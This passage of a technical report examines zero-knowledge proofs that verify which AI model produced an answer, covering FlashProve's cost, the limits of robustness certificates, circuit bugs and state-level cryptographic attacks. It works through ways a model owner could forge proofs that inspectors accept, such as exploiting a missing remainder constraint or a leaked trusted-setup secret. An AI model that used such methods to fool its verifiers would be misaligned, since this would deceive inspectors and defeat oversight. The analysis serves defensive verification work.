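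The third is to prove requests in batches. Each proof must open parts of the weight commitment at random positions, and the requests in a batch can share those openings. A single request takes 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. Larger batches help little. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64, which the developers warn is unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes.

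### One token or a thousand?

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026), each proof verified one token, calculated from a context of 1,024 tokens. If every token of a reply needed a separate proof, a 300-token reply would take 300 times as much proving time as the headline speed suggests.

According to the technical report's figures, as 孙 relays them, each proof in the main test checked only the first output token, confirming that it had the highest score of all possible next tokens. The developers also ran a test that checked every token of the reply, and proving took no measurable extra time. As in DeepProve, one pass yields the scores at every position, so checking one more token only adds a comparison of scores that the proof already covers.

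The figure of 110 tokens per second therefore counts every token the model processed, including the prompt. The speed is 39.1 tokens per second if only the reply tokens checked in the second test are counted, which implies replies of about 360 tokens in each window of 1,024. Estimates based on all tokens processed can use 110, but those based on reply tokens should use about 39, which makes the cost per token 2.8 times higher.

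Per GPU, proving a batch took about 72 times as long as running the same requests in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and about 94 times as long when vLLM ran at the highest load tested. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes this as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. But 孙 specifies that the comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which the model reads the whole text in one pass. Writing a reply one token at a time takes much more GPU time per token, so the overhead relative to the total GPU time for answering a customer should be lower.

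### What the prototype leaves out

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply together, roughly two pages of English. Commercial models read texts hundreds of times longer. Proving time for longer texts is hard to predict because in the attention step each token can draw on every earlier one. A text of 16,384 tokens is 16 times longer than one of 1,024 but has about 256 times as many such pairs of tokens, 134 million instead of 525,000. On one H100, proving the longer text would take about 2.5 minutes if the time grew in proportion to length, and about 40 minutes if it grew in proportion to the number of pairs.

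FlashProve also runs its proofs on an integer version of the model, which may differ from the floating-point version in use. The developers took public weights that a third party had rounded to 4 bits and converted them for integer arithmetic.

The prototype covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, whereas most chat services choose at random among likely tokens.

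Finally, the proof arrives minutes after the reply. A customer may act on a tampered answer before the check fails, and a failed check cannot undo a leak that an attacker has already made through a reply.

### A test suite of 10,000 requests

Suppose an inspector wants proofs for 10,000 test requests, each with 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply, for a model like Maverick.

- **Proving:** 10.24 million tokens at 110 per second take about 93,000 seconds, or 26 GPU-hours.
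- **Storage:** 10,000 proofs of 18.78 megabytes take up 188 gigabytes.
- **Checking:** 10,000 checks of 17 seconds take 47 hours on one machine with 24 threads.

If an H100 rents for three dollars an hour, the proving would cost under 80 dollars. The commitment would take another 39 minutes.

The inspector could cut the 47 hours to about 2.4 by running 24 checks side by side, one on each thread, assuming they did not slow one another down. Pogorelec reports 17 seconds for a check that uses all 24 threads and 21 seconds for one that uses a single thread, so the extra threads barely speed up a single check.

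For a lab that updates its model every week, FlashProve would cut the time to prove a test of 1,000 answers from 36 hours to about 2.6 hours, even with a much larger model. Proving that an attack search failed after 256,000 attempts would take about 27 days on one GPU, instead of more than a year. An inspector could divide either job among many GPUs.

Anthropic's developers suggest another use that fits this cost range. Before a software release, a provider could prove that a named model had spent at least a million tokens examining the new code and had found no vulnerability. At 39 reply tokens per second, this takes about 7 GPU-hours and produces 52 gigabytes of proofs. However, the current window would split the million tokens into about 2,700 separate short attempts, whereas a skilled human or a commercial coding agent would follow one line of investigation through many files.

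The estimate depends on the model's size, which developers of the leading closed models rarely publish. FlashProve's proving work grows with the number of active weights, so if a frontier model used 170 billion weights per token, ten times as many as Maverick, the 10,000 requests would need about 260 GPU-hours. Longer texts would increase the proving work faster. With 16,384 tokens per request, the suite would need between 400 and 6,600 GPU-hours on Maverick, depending on how much of the work grows with the number of token pairs. A state or a large company could afford even 6,600 GPU-hours, which would cost little compared with training the model.

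### Every reply of a large service

A provider that processes 25 trillion tokens a day, counting prompts and replies, would have to prove about 289 million tokens per second to cover them all. At 110 tokens per second per GPU, that would take about 2.6 million H100s doing nothing else. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 1.8 gigawatts. The proofs would take up about 460 petabytes a day. If the 25 trillion tokens counted only replies, and the prompts were additional and in the same proportion as in the test, the provider would need 7.4 million H100s.

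The calculation assumes that all requests fit in the short window and that the provider can fill every batch. By the same measurements, about 37,000 H100s could do the prefill for the same tokens without proofs.

A provider has much less to prove if an inspector selects a random sample of requests. At 72 times the compute of prefill, proving one request in 7,200 adds about 1 per cent to the compute used for prefill. In this example, that is 3.4 million proofs a day, which need about 360 H100s and 64 terabytes of storage. The inspector could check them on about 35 machines with 24 threads each.

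This sample exceeds the roughly 3 million exact proofs needed to catch a provider who falsifies one reply in a million, so it would catch such a provider on most days. The provider must commit to all its replies before it learns which ones the inspector will pick, and must keep the full record of each request until then.

### Robustness for a network with 16 billion weights

PANDA, which proves a CROWN certificate for a hidden network, took 226 seconds on a four-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons per layer. A plain ReLU network with 60 layers of 16,384 neurons would have about 16 billion weights, close to the number that Maverick uses per token.

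CROWN's running time grows as $m^2n^3$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons. The larger network has 15 times as many layers and 16 times as many neurons in each, so the work grows by a factor of

$$15^2 \times 16^3 = 225 \times 4096 = 921{,}600.$$

Multiplying 226 seconds by this factor gives 208 million seconds, or about 6.6 years on one processor core, for one box around one input.

This is probably too high, because the proof does not repeat CROWN's multiplications. With sumcheck, the owner's extra work for a matrix product grows with the number of matrix entries, $n^2$, as does the number of lookups. If the proving time grows as $m^2n^2$, it increases by a factor of 57,600, to about 150 days. That may be too low, because the measured times rose from 42 seconds for two layers to 226 for four, a factor of 5.4, where growth with $m^2$ would give 4. Extrapolating from 4 layers to 60 therefore leaves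 a wide margin of error in both directions.

Computing time alone would not stop a determined owner, since 6.6 years of work would take 2.4 days if it divided perfectly among 1,000 cores. Memory would be a harder problem, because the proof would have to cover about 480 billion coefficients in the transcript.

A proof for a transformer would take far longer than one for a plain ReLU network because a transformer has a separate set of values for each token. With a prompt of 100 tokens, each layer has 1.6 million values instead of 16,384. Attention mixes the tokens, so a bound on any one value can depend on all the values in the layer below. The coefficient tables then have 100 times as many rows and columns, and so 10,000 times as many entries. If proving time grows in proportion, the 6.6 years become 66,000. A careful design could avoid some of this work, but no published system has proved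 such a bound for a transformer in zero knowledge.

### Would the bounds still certify anything?

Even if an owner could do all this computation, the certificate would be useful only if CROWN's lower bound on the margin were zero or more, which becomes less likely as networks get deeper. Each layer's lines are slightly loose, which widens the next layer's ranges, and wider ranges make that layer's lines looser still.

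If each layer multiplies the width of the ranges by 1.5, then after 60 layers they are $1.5^{60}$, or about 37 billion, times as wide as the input box. To keep the uncertainty at the output below one unit, the owner would have to shrink the box to a radius of about $10^{-11}$. In the 16-bit floating-point formats that language models commonly use, neighbouring numbers near 1 are about a thousandth or more apart. A box that small around $x_0$ would contain no other input the model could receive, so the certificate would guarantee no more than an ordinary output proof. If each layer multiplied the width by only 1.1, the total factor would be about 300, which might leave a usable box. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the network. Training can keep the factor low, but this usually reduces accuracy.

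Attention makes the bounds looser in a way that plain ReLU networks don't, because it multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. If $a$ and $b$ are each between −1 and 1, the best straight-line lower bounds on $ab$ are $a + b - 1$ and $-a - b - 1$. Both equal −1 at $a = b = 0$, where the true product is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the product is a square and is never negative, but a verifier that treats them separately still allows −1.

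Softmax adds to the problem. Suppose two earlier words have equal scores and each score can move by 0.5 either way. The first word's share of attention then lies between 27 and 73 per cent. If each score can move by 5, the share can be anything from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent, so the verifier can't tell which word the model is attending to and has to allow for both possibilities in every later layer.

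Researchers have certified only small transformers. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that encloses the network's values in sets that track how the values depend on one another. The method certified radii 28 times larger on average than those of the best earlier method. It also certified classifiers against an attacker who may replace any word with a synonym, which is a much more meaningful set of changes to text than small shifts in a list of numbers. These classifiers chose one label for a whole text and were tiny compared with commercial language models.

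A chatbot's reply is harder to certify. It contains hundreds of tokens, each chosen from more than 100,000 possibilities, and the two best candidates are often nearly tied. If each choice had a 99 per cent chance of being certifiable, independently of the others, a 300-token reply would have only a 5 per cent chance of being certifiable throughout. After a small change to the prompt, the model may also refuse a harmful request in different words. That refusal is just as safe, but it would break a certificate that required identical output. The certified region would also have to cover the rewordings an attacker might try, which lie far outside any box that CROWN could certify.

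PANDA is more practical for probes, the small classifiers that developers attach to a large model to read its internal values. A probe with two layers of 128 neurons, trained to flag dangerous requests, would be the size of the medical network for which PANDA produced a proof in 23 seconds. The owner could prove that small changes in the internal values would not switch off the flag. The proof would not cover the billions of weights that turn a prompt into those values, so it would not show how much an attacker can change the values by rewording the prompt.

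## Can software bugs make a verifier accept a false proof?

Software bugs can make a verifier accept a false proof. Soundness bounds, such as *Sable*'s error of $2^{-103}$ per attempt, apply to the protocol as specified, not to the software an inspector runs. One missing equation in that software can raise a cheating owner's chance of success from almost zero to certainty. Researchers have found such errors, including one in a system that was already in production and had passed security audits.

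### Where an error can enter

An accepted proof means that the statement is true only if five things are correct.

| Layer | What it does | What an error could let an owner do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Lists the public facts that the proof is about | Attach the proof for a harmless reply to a harmful one |
| Circuit | Expresses the computation as equations | Choose a false intermediate value that no equation rules out |
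| Compiler | Turns a description of the model into the circuit | The same, even though the description was correct |
| Proof system | Sets the commitments and the random questions | Influence a question, for example through a value left out of the Fiat–Shamir hash |
| Verifier program | Checks the file | Pass with part of the proof missing |

The table omits the owner's proving program because soundness has to hold whatever program the owner runs. A bug in that program can make honest proofs fail or leak the weights, but it cannot make the verifier accept a false statement if the five layers are correct. The inspector therefore doesn't need to trust the GPU code that does most of the computation.

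### How one missing check flips a verdict

The unchecked remainder that let an owner turn −0.06 into 3.125 can also reverse a model's answer. Suppose a risk model multiplies a patient's test value by its only weight, divides by 32 to rescale, and reports "high risk" if the result is 20 or more. The committed weight is 20 and the patient's value is 40, so the product is 800, the rescaled result is 25 and the correct answer is "high risk". The circuit contains four conditions:

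1. $v = w \times x$
2. $v = 32q + r$
3. $q$ lies between 0 and 1,000
4. the output is "high risk" exactly when $q \geq 20$

The designer forgot a fifth condition, that $r$ lies between 0 and 31. An owner who wants to prove "low risk" sets $q = 5$ and $r = 640$. Then $32 \times 5 + 640 = 800$, all four conditions hold, and the inspector's program accepts the proof. The cryptography works correctly, since the owner knows numbers that satisfy every equation in the circuit. The owner can use the same trick to produce a proof of either verdict for any patient.

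Ordinary testing would not reveal the omission. An honest owner's program computes the true quotient and remainder, so every test run gives the right answer and a valid proof.

A check that is too loose causes a smaller error that is harder to notice. If the designer includes the fifth condition but uses a table of 64 rows instead of 32, the owner can replace $q = 25$, $r = 0$ with $q = 24$, $r = 32$. This changes one value by only one unit, but the owner can do the same at every neuron. If 1,000 such neurons feed a sum with a weight of 10 each, the sum drops by 10,000, or about 312 after the next rescaling.

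### What researchers have found

To find missing equations, a tester has to act like a cheating owner. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) did this in *ARGUZZ* for six zkVMs, which are systems that prove a program ran correctly. Each zkVM has one fixed circuit for all programs.

One testing tool writes several programs that compute the same thing in different ways and combines them into one program that reports whether the results match. It then corrupts a single instruction on the owner's side and leaves the verifier unchanged. A correct run never reports a mismatch, so if the corrupted run reports one and the verifier still accepts the proof, the proof system is missing an equation.

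Hochrainer and colleagues found eleven bugs in three of the systems: RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. Eight made honest proofs fail, and three could make the verifier accept false proofs. In RISC Zero, the circuit did not properly distinguish the first operand of an instruction from the second, so the verifier accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. The developers paid a $50,000 bounty for this bug and changed 43 files to fix it.

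The compilers and libraries that people use to write circuits have similar faults. In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) tested four toolsets (Circom, Corset, gnark and Noir). They ran a program on two inputs that give different outputs, then built a false witness from the first input, the second output and a mixture of the intermediate values from both runs, which a correct system must reject. They found thirteen bugs, seven of which could let a false proof through. Corset's compiler dropped equations that should have followed a return statement. Circom's prover flipped a sign when it converted equations to its internal format. A Noir library routine did not constrain a yes-or-no flag to match the numbers it described. The developers fixed six of the seven, and the remaining one affects a format not used in production. With the same computing budget, a tool that tried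 only valid witnesses exposed none of the failures that the false witnesses had revealed.

However, finding no bugs in such a search is only weak evidence of safety. Watzinger and colleagues repeated the search for bugs they already knew about, using ten runs of up to a week each. They found the flag bug in nine runs, after a median of three days, but the return-statement bug in only one. Their method would never find the missing remainder check in the risk model, because it only recombines values from honest runs, and an honest run never produces a remainder of 640.

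Automated checkers that analyse a circuit without running it also miss many bugs. Chaliasos and colleagues catalogued 141 real vulnerabilities in zkSNARK software in 2024. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) extended the Circom part of that collection from 29 bugs to 70 and tested six tools on them. Together, the six tools found 32 of the 70 bugs when the faulty code was isolated. In the original projects, they found only 11 of the 56 bugs that still compiled. They caught every isolated case in which a program computed a value but no equation constrained it, and none of the errors in a circuit's overall design. The study did not count false alarms.

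Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed 48 people who build or audit such systems. They considered missing constraints the best-covered problem. They saw the main gaps in the coverage of equations that express the wrong meaning, mistakes with the Fiat–Shamir transform, and the connection between a proof system and the software around it.

These counts include only bugs that have been found, so they are weak evidence of how many remain. A flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, could have allowed counterfeiting and went undetected for years. An attacker exploited a bug in another payment system, Aztec Connect, and took about $2.1 million.

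### Speed against safety in neural-network circuits

Neither bug-hunting tool targeted circuits compiled from neural networks. Errors in these circuits are harder to spot because an inspector has no independent way to tell whether a hidden model really answered "low risk", whereas anyone can see that 7 divided by 5 does not leave a remainder of 0. A network also repeats the same few building blocks hundreds of times, so an error in one block recurs in every layer that uses it.

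Developers also face constant pressure to remove checks, because checks make proofs slow. In the circuits that Xue and colleagues studied, up to 48.7 per cent of the constraints were checks that other parts of the circuit already implied. For example, if an activation step limits its output to between 0 and 1,000 and the next layer limits the same number to between 0 and 500, the first limit adds work without excluding any values.

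Deciding which checks to remove is risky, because two checks can each be unnecessary while the pair is essential. Take three conditions:

$$x + y = 10, \qquad 0 \leq x \leq 10, \qquad 0 \leq y \leq 10.$$

The equation and the limit on either variable imply the limit on the other, so a designer could delete either limit. If two engineers each delete a different one, the owner can set $x = 1{,}000$ and $y = -990$.

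Xue and colleagues wrote a program that avoids this circularity. It works out what the circuit implies about each value and records which constraints led to each conclusion. It then removes a check only if the remaining constraints still lead to the same conclusion without relying on the check itself. On circuits of up to 25.3 million constraints from two widely used compilers, ezkl and zkml, it removed an average of 25.5 per cent of constraints and cut proving time by an average of 33.4 per cent and by up to 72.8 per cent. Earlier optimisers, which use only the form of the equations, removed at most 0.4 per cent of constraints.

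Much of this speedup comes with no loss of soundness. But the method guarantees only that the smaller circuit accepts nothing the original would have rejected. If the original lacked the remainder check, so does the smaller one. The smaller circuit is also easier to break when developers edit it. Once the limit of 1,000 is removed, the activation step depends on the next layer's limit of 500, so a developer who later changes that layer can make the activation step unsound without touching it. Developers would have to rerun the analysis after every such change.

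### Proving the software correct

The strongest defense against these bugs is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the proof system has none. According to *Sable*, the developers of Anthropic's FlashProve have proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge, but have only tested its C++ and GPU programs. FlashProve has both a verifier checked in Lean and a faster one in C++, and its developers warn that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may differ. An inspector could run both verifiers on every file, so that a bug in the C++ verifier alone would not be enough to get a false proof accepted. This would not catch a mistake in the equations for the network, because both verifiers use them.

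Song's FlashProve-Next partly covers those equations. Its 696 Lean definitions and theorems include verifiers that can run and six of the circuit's building blocks. Song lists what Lean has not checked, including the link between the code that builds the circuit and the equations in the theorems.

The risk model's error was in that link. A mathematician could prove in Lean that the output is correct if the four conditions hold and $r$ lies between 0 and 31. The theorem is true, but the circuit does not enforce the bounds on $r$, so the owner can still cheat.

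*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) examines this problem for GKR, a protocol that proves a layered circuit was evaluated correctly, using one sumcheck per layer. The circuits check updates to a database summarised by a single hash. For a circuit with 20 layers that each read about a million values, Kim's formula limits the protocol's soundness error to about $2^{-112}$. But if the circuit lacks a check, the protocol proves a weaker statement than intended with probability one.

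Kim also found an equation in the circuit that could be removed without invalidating a theorem about honestly prepared inputs, because those inputs satisfy it automatically. Only a theorem about every input that the verifier might accept shows that the equation is necessary. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the core of the argument. The theorem about arbitrary inputs has only a paper proof, which builds on the checked part, and all the bounds apply to the interactive protocol, before the Fiat–Shamir transform.

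The most detailed audit of a claim of formal verification concerns SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified its circuit for 62 processor instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The other eleven had several faults:

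- One theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted it, but it guaranteed nothing. The cause was a copying error, and the circuit itself turned out to be correct.
- Six theorems about loading data from memory relied on unfinished steps, and four of those also described the wrong operation, loading one byte where the instruction loads two or four.
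- Three instructions had no theorem.
- The theorem for a jump instruction assumed away some valid inputs. On those inputs the real system crashed, which blocks honest proofs but does not admit false ones.

Even the 51 good theorems each cover only one instruction. The announcement stated that it assumed the instructions are joined correctly into one run and that memory stays consistent. Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks found the empty theorem and the wrong specifications by having an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and check whether each was reasonable. An inspector could repeat this check on any system.

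Succinct's researchers had a better experience formally verifying VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The theory took 30 pages of new argument, and Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Anthropic's models to translate the main theorems into Lean and prove them. This exposed an error in the VEIL paper, which had claimed that one protocol leaked no information to an honest verifier when it leaked a negligible amount. The error did not affect soundness, and Dalal considers it irrelevant in practice.

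The more worrying mistakes were in the definitions, which no computer can check against what people meant. In some versions, the model had defined a cheating owner who forgot part of what a real one would know at that stage, so a soundness theorem built on that definition would protect only against owners who forget it. People caught these mistakes by comparing the Lean code with the English, and Dalal recommends writing the definitions by hand.

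Lean itself can also have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in the kernel, the small program that checks each proof. Lean's developers twice published accounts of such flaws in August 2026. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. One of the four has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that built it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

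### From the theorem to the running program

For an inspector, the most useful theorem would be about the verifier program as it runs on the inspector's machine. Recent work on other cryptographic software makes this look achievable. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate production Rust code into Lean, where AI systems complete the proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) worked at the level of machine code. Their agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging service Signal, using about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. Readers have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, rather than the whole proof.

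A verifier for FlashProve would be a natural target for formal verification, because the inspector needs a guarantee only for the program that checks the files. The owner's GPU code could stay unverified. The theorem would also have to cover the circuit, so that an accepted file implies a correct run of the stated network. Otherwise, even a perfect verifier would accept the false "low risk" proof.

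Until someone proves such a theorem, an inspector can ask for proofs of the same statement from two proof systems built by different teams. A cheating owner would then need to exploit a flaw in both. The owner has to produce both proofs, and the protection is weaker if the two systems share a compiler or library.

Inspectors also need a plan for bugs discovered after they have accepted proofs. A forged file looks like any other, and because the proof is zero-knowledge, nobody can open it later to check whether its remainder was 640. But the owner can prove the old statements again with the corrected circuit, against the same commitment $c$. This would take an honest owner about as much computation as the original proofs, and an owner who had forged a result could not do it. The method works only if the flaw was not in the commitment and the owner still has the old weights, so the rules should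 require owners to keep the weights for as long as anyone relies on the proofs.

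## Could a state break the cryptography behind the proofs?

No published attack gives a state a practical way to forge a proof about an ordinary neural network, provided that the proof system has a wide safety margin and depends on no secret the state might hold. This is less reassuring about a government than about a company, because governments employ cryptanalysts who do not publish. British government mathematicians found the method now known as RSA encryption in 1973, four years before academics did, and the government kept it secret until 1997. More recently, Google proved facts about a quantum circuit for code-breaking without publishing the circuit, as Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes, but a state with such a circuit would have no reason to announce even those facts.

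A government can also make more attempts. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, a cheating owner can retry in private until the hash produces questions that suit a false proof. Suppose a state has a million chips that each test 10 billion hash values per second. It could make $2^{64}$ attempts, the number that Song allows for in FlashProve-Next, in about half an hour, and $2^{78}$ in a year.

Song's margin is large enough to withstand this. The default proof checks 105 random samples from each of three parts of the computation. If half of one part is false, all 105 samples miss it with probability $2^{-105}$, so a year of attempts succeeds with probability at most $2^{-27}$, or about one in 130 million. *Sable*, with an error of $2^{-103}$ per attempt, would give the state about a one in 30 million chance. Each real attempt takes far more work than one hash, so the true chances are lower. But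 a system with an error of $2^{-80}$, which is enough against most companies, could give this state a one in four chance.

### Trusted setups

Some proof systems need a trusted setup, a preparatory step that produces public numbers for every prover and verifier to use. It starts from a secret number $s$ that somebody has to destroy. In a common version, the setup publishes points on an elliptic curve that hide $s$, $s^2$, $s^3$ and so on. Nobody knows how to extract the number from such a point with an ordinary computer, but anyone can add the hidden numbers together or multiply them by known ones. To commit to the weights 2 and 3, the network's owner computes a point that hides $2 + 3s$.

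If $s = 5$, that point contains 17. The weights 7 and 2 give the same point, because $7 + 2 \times 5 = 17$. Only an owner who knows $s$ can find a second set of weights like this. That owner could publish one commitment, prove test results with a safe model and later prove replies with a different one, and every file would pass the inspector's check. A state would therefore reject a setup that its rival had run alone.

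In a joint ceremony, each participant multiplies $s$ by a secret factor of its own. For example, the first participant picks 4 and publishes it in locked form. The second multiplies the locked number by 6 without learning the 4, and the third multiplies the result by 3. The final $s$ is 72, and nobody knows it unless all three pool their factors. Each participant also publishes evidence that it multiplied the previous number instead of replacing it. One honest participant is enough to keep $s$ secret. If the second participant destroys its 6, the others know only that $s$ is 12 times an unknown number, so $s$ could still be any non-zero value in the finite field.

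This arrangement suits rivals because each can contribute a factor and then needs to trust only its own officials, computer and source of random numbers. A state that joins later can also multiply in a factor, but every owner must then commit again because existing commitments use the old $s$. A leaked $s$ would not expose the weights if the owners had masked their commitments with random numbers.

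The published points stay the same for years, so a state could spend years trying to extract $s$ from a single set of points. Anyone who succeeds can forge any later proof that uses the setup.

### Hardness assumptions

Systems without a setup have no such secret. Their designers derive any public numbers from a hash of an agreed text, or use only the hash function. Yunxiao Wang's method for merging layer proofs needs no setup, and neither does *BinarySpartan* (2026), a general proof system from Srinath Setty of Microsoft.

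Even without a setup, soundness depends on a hardness assumption, the assumption that nobody can solve a certain problem in a feasible time. Elliptic-curve systems assume that nobody can recover the numbers hidden in curve points. Hash-based systems assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or predict or steer the hash values. Lattice-based systems rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors or nearby points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions.

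a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* presents a lattice-based version of the proof system Jolt and says that nearly all production systems built to resist quantum computers have used hashes. LayerZero, a blockchain company, now has both. As Chowdhary (2026) reports in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, it added a hash-based prover on 29 November to the lattice-based one it already had.

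| Family | Trusted setup | Effect of a large quantum computer | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | In some designs | Breaks soundness | PANDA, zkLLM |
| Hash functions | None | Weakens it, and a long enough hash compensates | FlashProve, FlashProve-Next, *BinarySpartan*, Jolt Pro's newer prover |
| Lattices | Usually none | No practical attack known | Lattice Jolt, Jolt Pro's older prover |

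PANDA uses the curve BN254. Cryptographers once estimated that breaking it would take about $2^{128}$ operations, but better methods published in 2016 cut the estimate to around $2^{100}$. The state with a million chips would still need about four million years. A large quantum computer would need far less time, because Shor's algorithm solves the underlying problem efficiently. Finding an input with a given 256-bit hash would still take a quantum computer about $2^{128}$ steps with the best general search method.

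Microsoft announced another system, Magnetar, in October 2026. Microsoft Research's *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (2026), also by Setty, claims quantum-resistant security for proofs about programs in standard programming languages. If that claim holds, Magnetar's soundness does not depend on elliptic curves. Because it handles ordinary programs, an inspector might use it to check an evaluation's scoring and tool results as well as the network itself.

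The choice of hash function matters when the prover is a state. Many proof systems use newer functions that fit easily into circuits, but cryptanalysts have had less time to study them. BinarySpartan makes older functions more practical by proving 255,000 evaluations per second on a laptop of SHA-256, which researchers have attacked for over twenty years. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that researchers at the foundation, which funds development of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, also chose a familiar function, one that Ethereum already uses, as the foundation prepares for quantum and AI-assisted attacks.

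### Forging now and reading later

A state that wants to forge a proof has to break the system before the inspector accepts the file. If an inspector accepted a proof in 2027 and kept a dated copy, a quantum computer built in 2040 would not make the proven statement false. But undated proofs would become worthless, because anyone with the computer could forge one and claim it was from 2027. Commitments need protection for longer than individual proofs, because an owner who still relies in 2040 on a commitment from 2027 could use a break to substitute other weights. The parties should therefore replace old commitments before a break looks near, and prove that the old and new ones contain the same weights.

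A rival that wants to break the secrecy of the proofs can store every one it receives and attack them decades later with better machines. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that officials already worry about encrypted data that someone collects today and decrypts in ten years. An old model's weights lose commercial value quickly, but they may still reveal training data or a weakness that newer models share.

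How much a recorded file could reveal depends on how the system masks it. Suppose the designers left out the masking and a quantum computer opened every published curve point. Each point on BN254 would yield one 254-bit number. A model with 13 billion 16-bit weights contains up to 208 billion bits, so a rival would need at least 820 million such numbers to recover all the weights. Ten thousand test proofs would probably fall short, but a service that proved every reply might publish enough points within days.

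With a Pedersen commitment, the owner adds a random multiple of a second curve point, so that every possible $W$ fits the published value equally well. This hides the weights unconditionally, even from a quantum computer. But it weakens soundness, because other weights also match the commitment and only the difficulty of finding them stops the owner from switching. No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. For a treaty, unconditional hiding is usually the better choice, since the weights may need protection for decades and the binding has to hold only until the next commitment.

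Unconditional secrecy for a whole proof also requires equally strong masks on every other value in the file. An elliptic-curve system such as zkLLM can achieve that in principle. PANDA's current program and Sable do not reliably hide anything, because neither is zero-knowledge. FlashProve is zero-knowledge, but its secrecy depends on a hash function. If the hash is treated as an ideal random function, and the random number inside each hash is much longer than the output, almost every $W$ fits the commitment. Song's FlashProve-Next also returns an encrypted record of the conversation's hidden state to the customer, and a rival who kept that record could read it if the encryption ever failed.

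### Weaker guarantees for hash-based proofs

Many hash-based systems lost part of their theoretical support in November 2025. The owner uses a Reed–Solomon code to turn the data into a longer, redundant row of numbers, and commits to the row with hashes. The inspector then opens random positions to test whether the row is valid. If the row is twice as long as the data, designers can prove that each opening catches a seriously false row about 29 per cent of the time. Many designers relied on a conjecture that put the figure at almost 50 per cent. For an error of $2^{-100}$, the inspector needs about 200 openings under the proven figure and about 100 under the conjectured one.

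The conjecture is false. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several versions of it, including those behind the widely used FRI, STIR and WHIR. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, three papers from that period refute it. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, later found a simple counterexample. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) report that several deployed systems operate in the affected range.

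None of these papers forges a proof. The counterexamples apply when the assumed catch rate is close to 50 per cent, and the notes to a Zero Knowledge podcast episode with Fenzi and Sanso describe the loss of conjectured security as slight. However, a system with 100 openings now has a proven error of only $2^{-50}$, which is too weak against a state that can make $2^{78}$ attempts. The real error is probably much smaller, but an inspector facing secret cryptanalysis should not have to rely on an unproven estimate.

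The proven setting is practical. In one published test of *leanVM*, leanEthereum's hash-based proof system for Ethereum, it increased the file from 176 to 338 kilobytes and slowed proving by about 2 per cent. If FlashProve's files grew by the same factor, the proofs for 10,000 test requests would take up about 360 gigabytes instead of 188.

### False proofs through Fiat–Shamir

The security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform treat the hash as a perfectly random function. Real hash functions are public programs, and a scheme proved secure in the idealised model can be completely insecure in practice (*how to prove false statements part 2*, Matthew Green's cryptography blog, 2025). Until 2025, the known failures were in protocols that researchers had contrived to demonstrate the problem. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found a failure in a popular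 protocol based on GKR, which applies sumcheck layer by layer.

The attack works with any hash function. Given a circuit and a false output, an attacker can write a second circuit that computes the same results as the first but also lets the attacker prove the false output. Testing the second circuit would not reveal the problem. The forgery needs a specially written circuit, so it doesn't apply directly to a proof about a standard transformer whose circuit the inspector generated with agreed software. A treaty should not let the owner supply the circuit, because the owner could then write one that allows forgery.

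Even then, some doubt remains because the weights are hidden and can encode a calculation. A large network with an ordinary layout might therefore do part of what the special circuit does. It is unclear whether an owner could use this to forge a proof.

### Live questions from the rival

The parties can avoid the problem by dropping the transform. The owner sends its commitments, the inspector replies with random numbers from its own generator, and they repeat this until the proof is complete. The owner cannot predict the numbers, and it cannot retry in private because the inspector sees every failed attempt. If the proof is designed to give a false claim a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, that is then its actual chance on each attempt.

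Live questions take time because a Sable proof involves about a million random numbers. If each needed its own exchange between distant capitals, at a fifth of a second per round trip, one proof would take more than two days. A device that the inspector placed in the owner's building could answer in a millisecond, which would cut the total to about 17 minutes. Many questions can also share one exchange, which reduces the time further.

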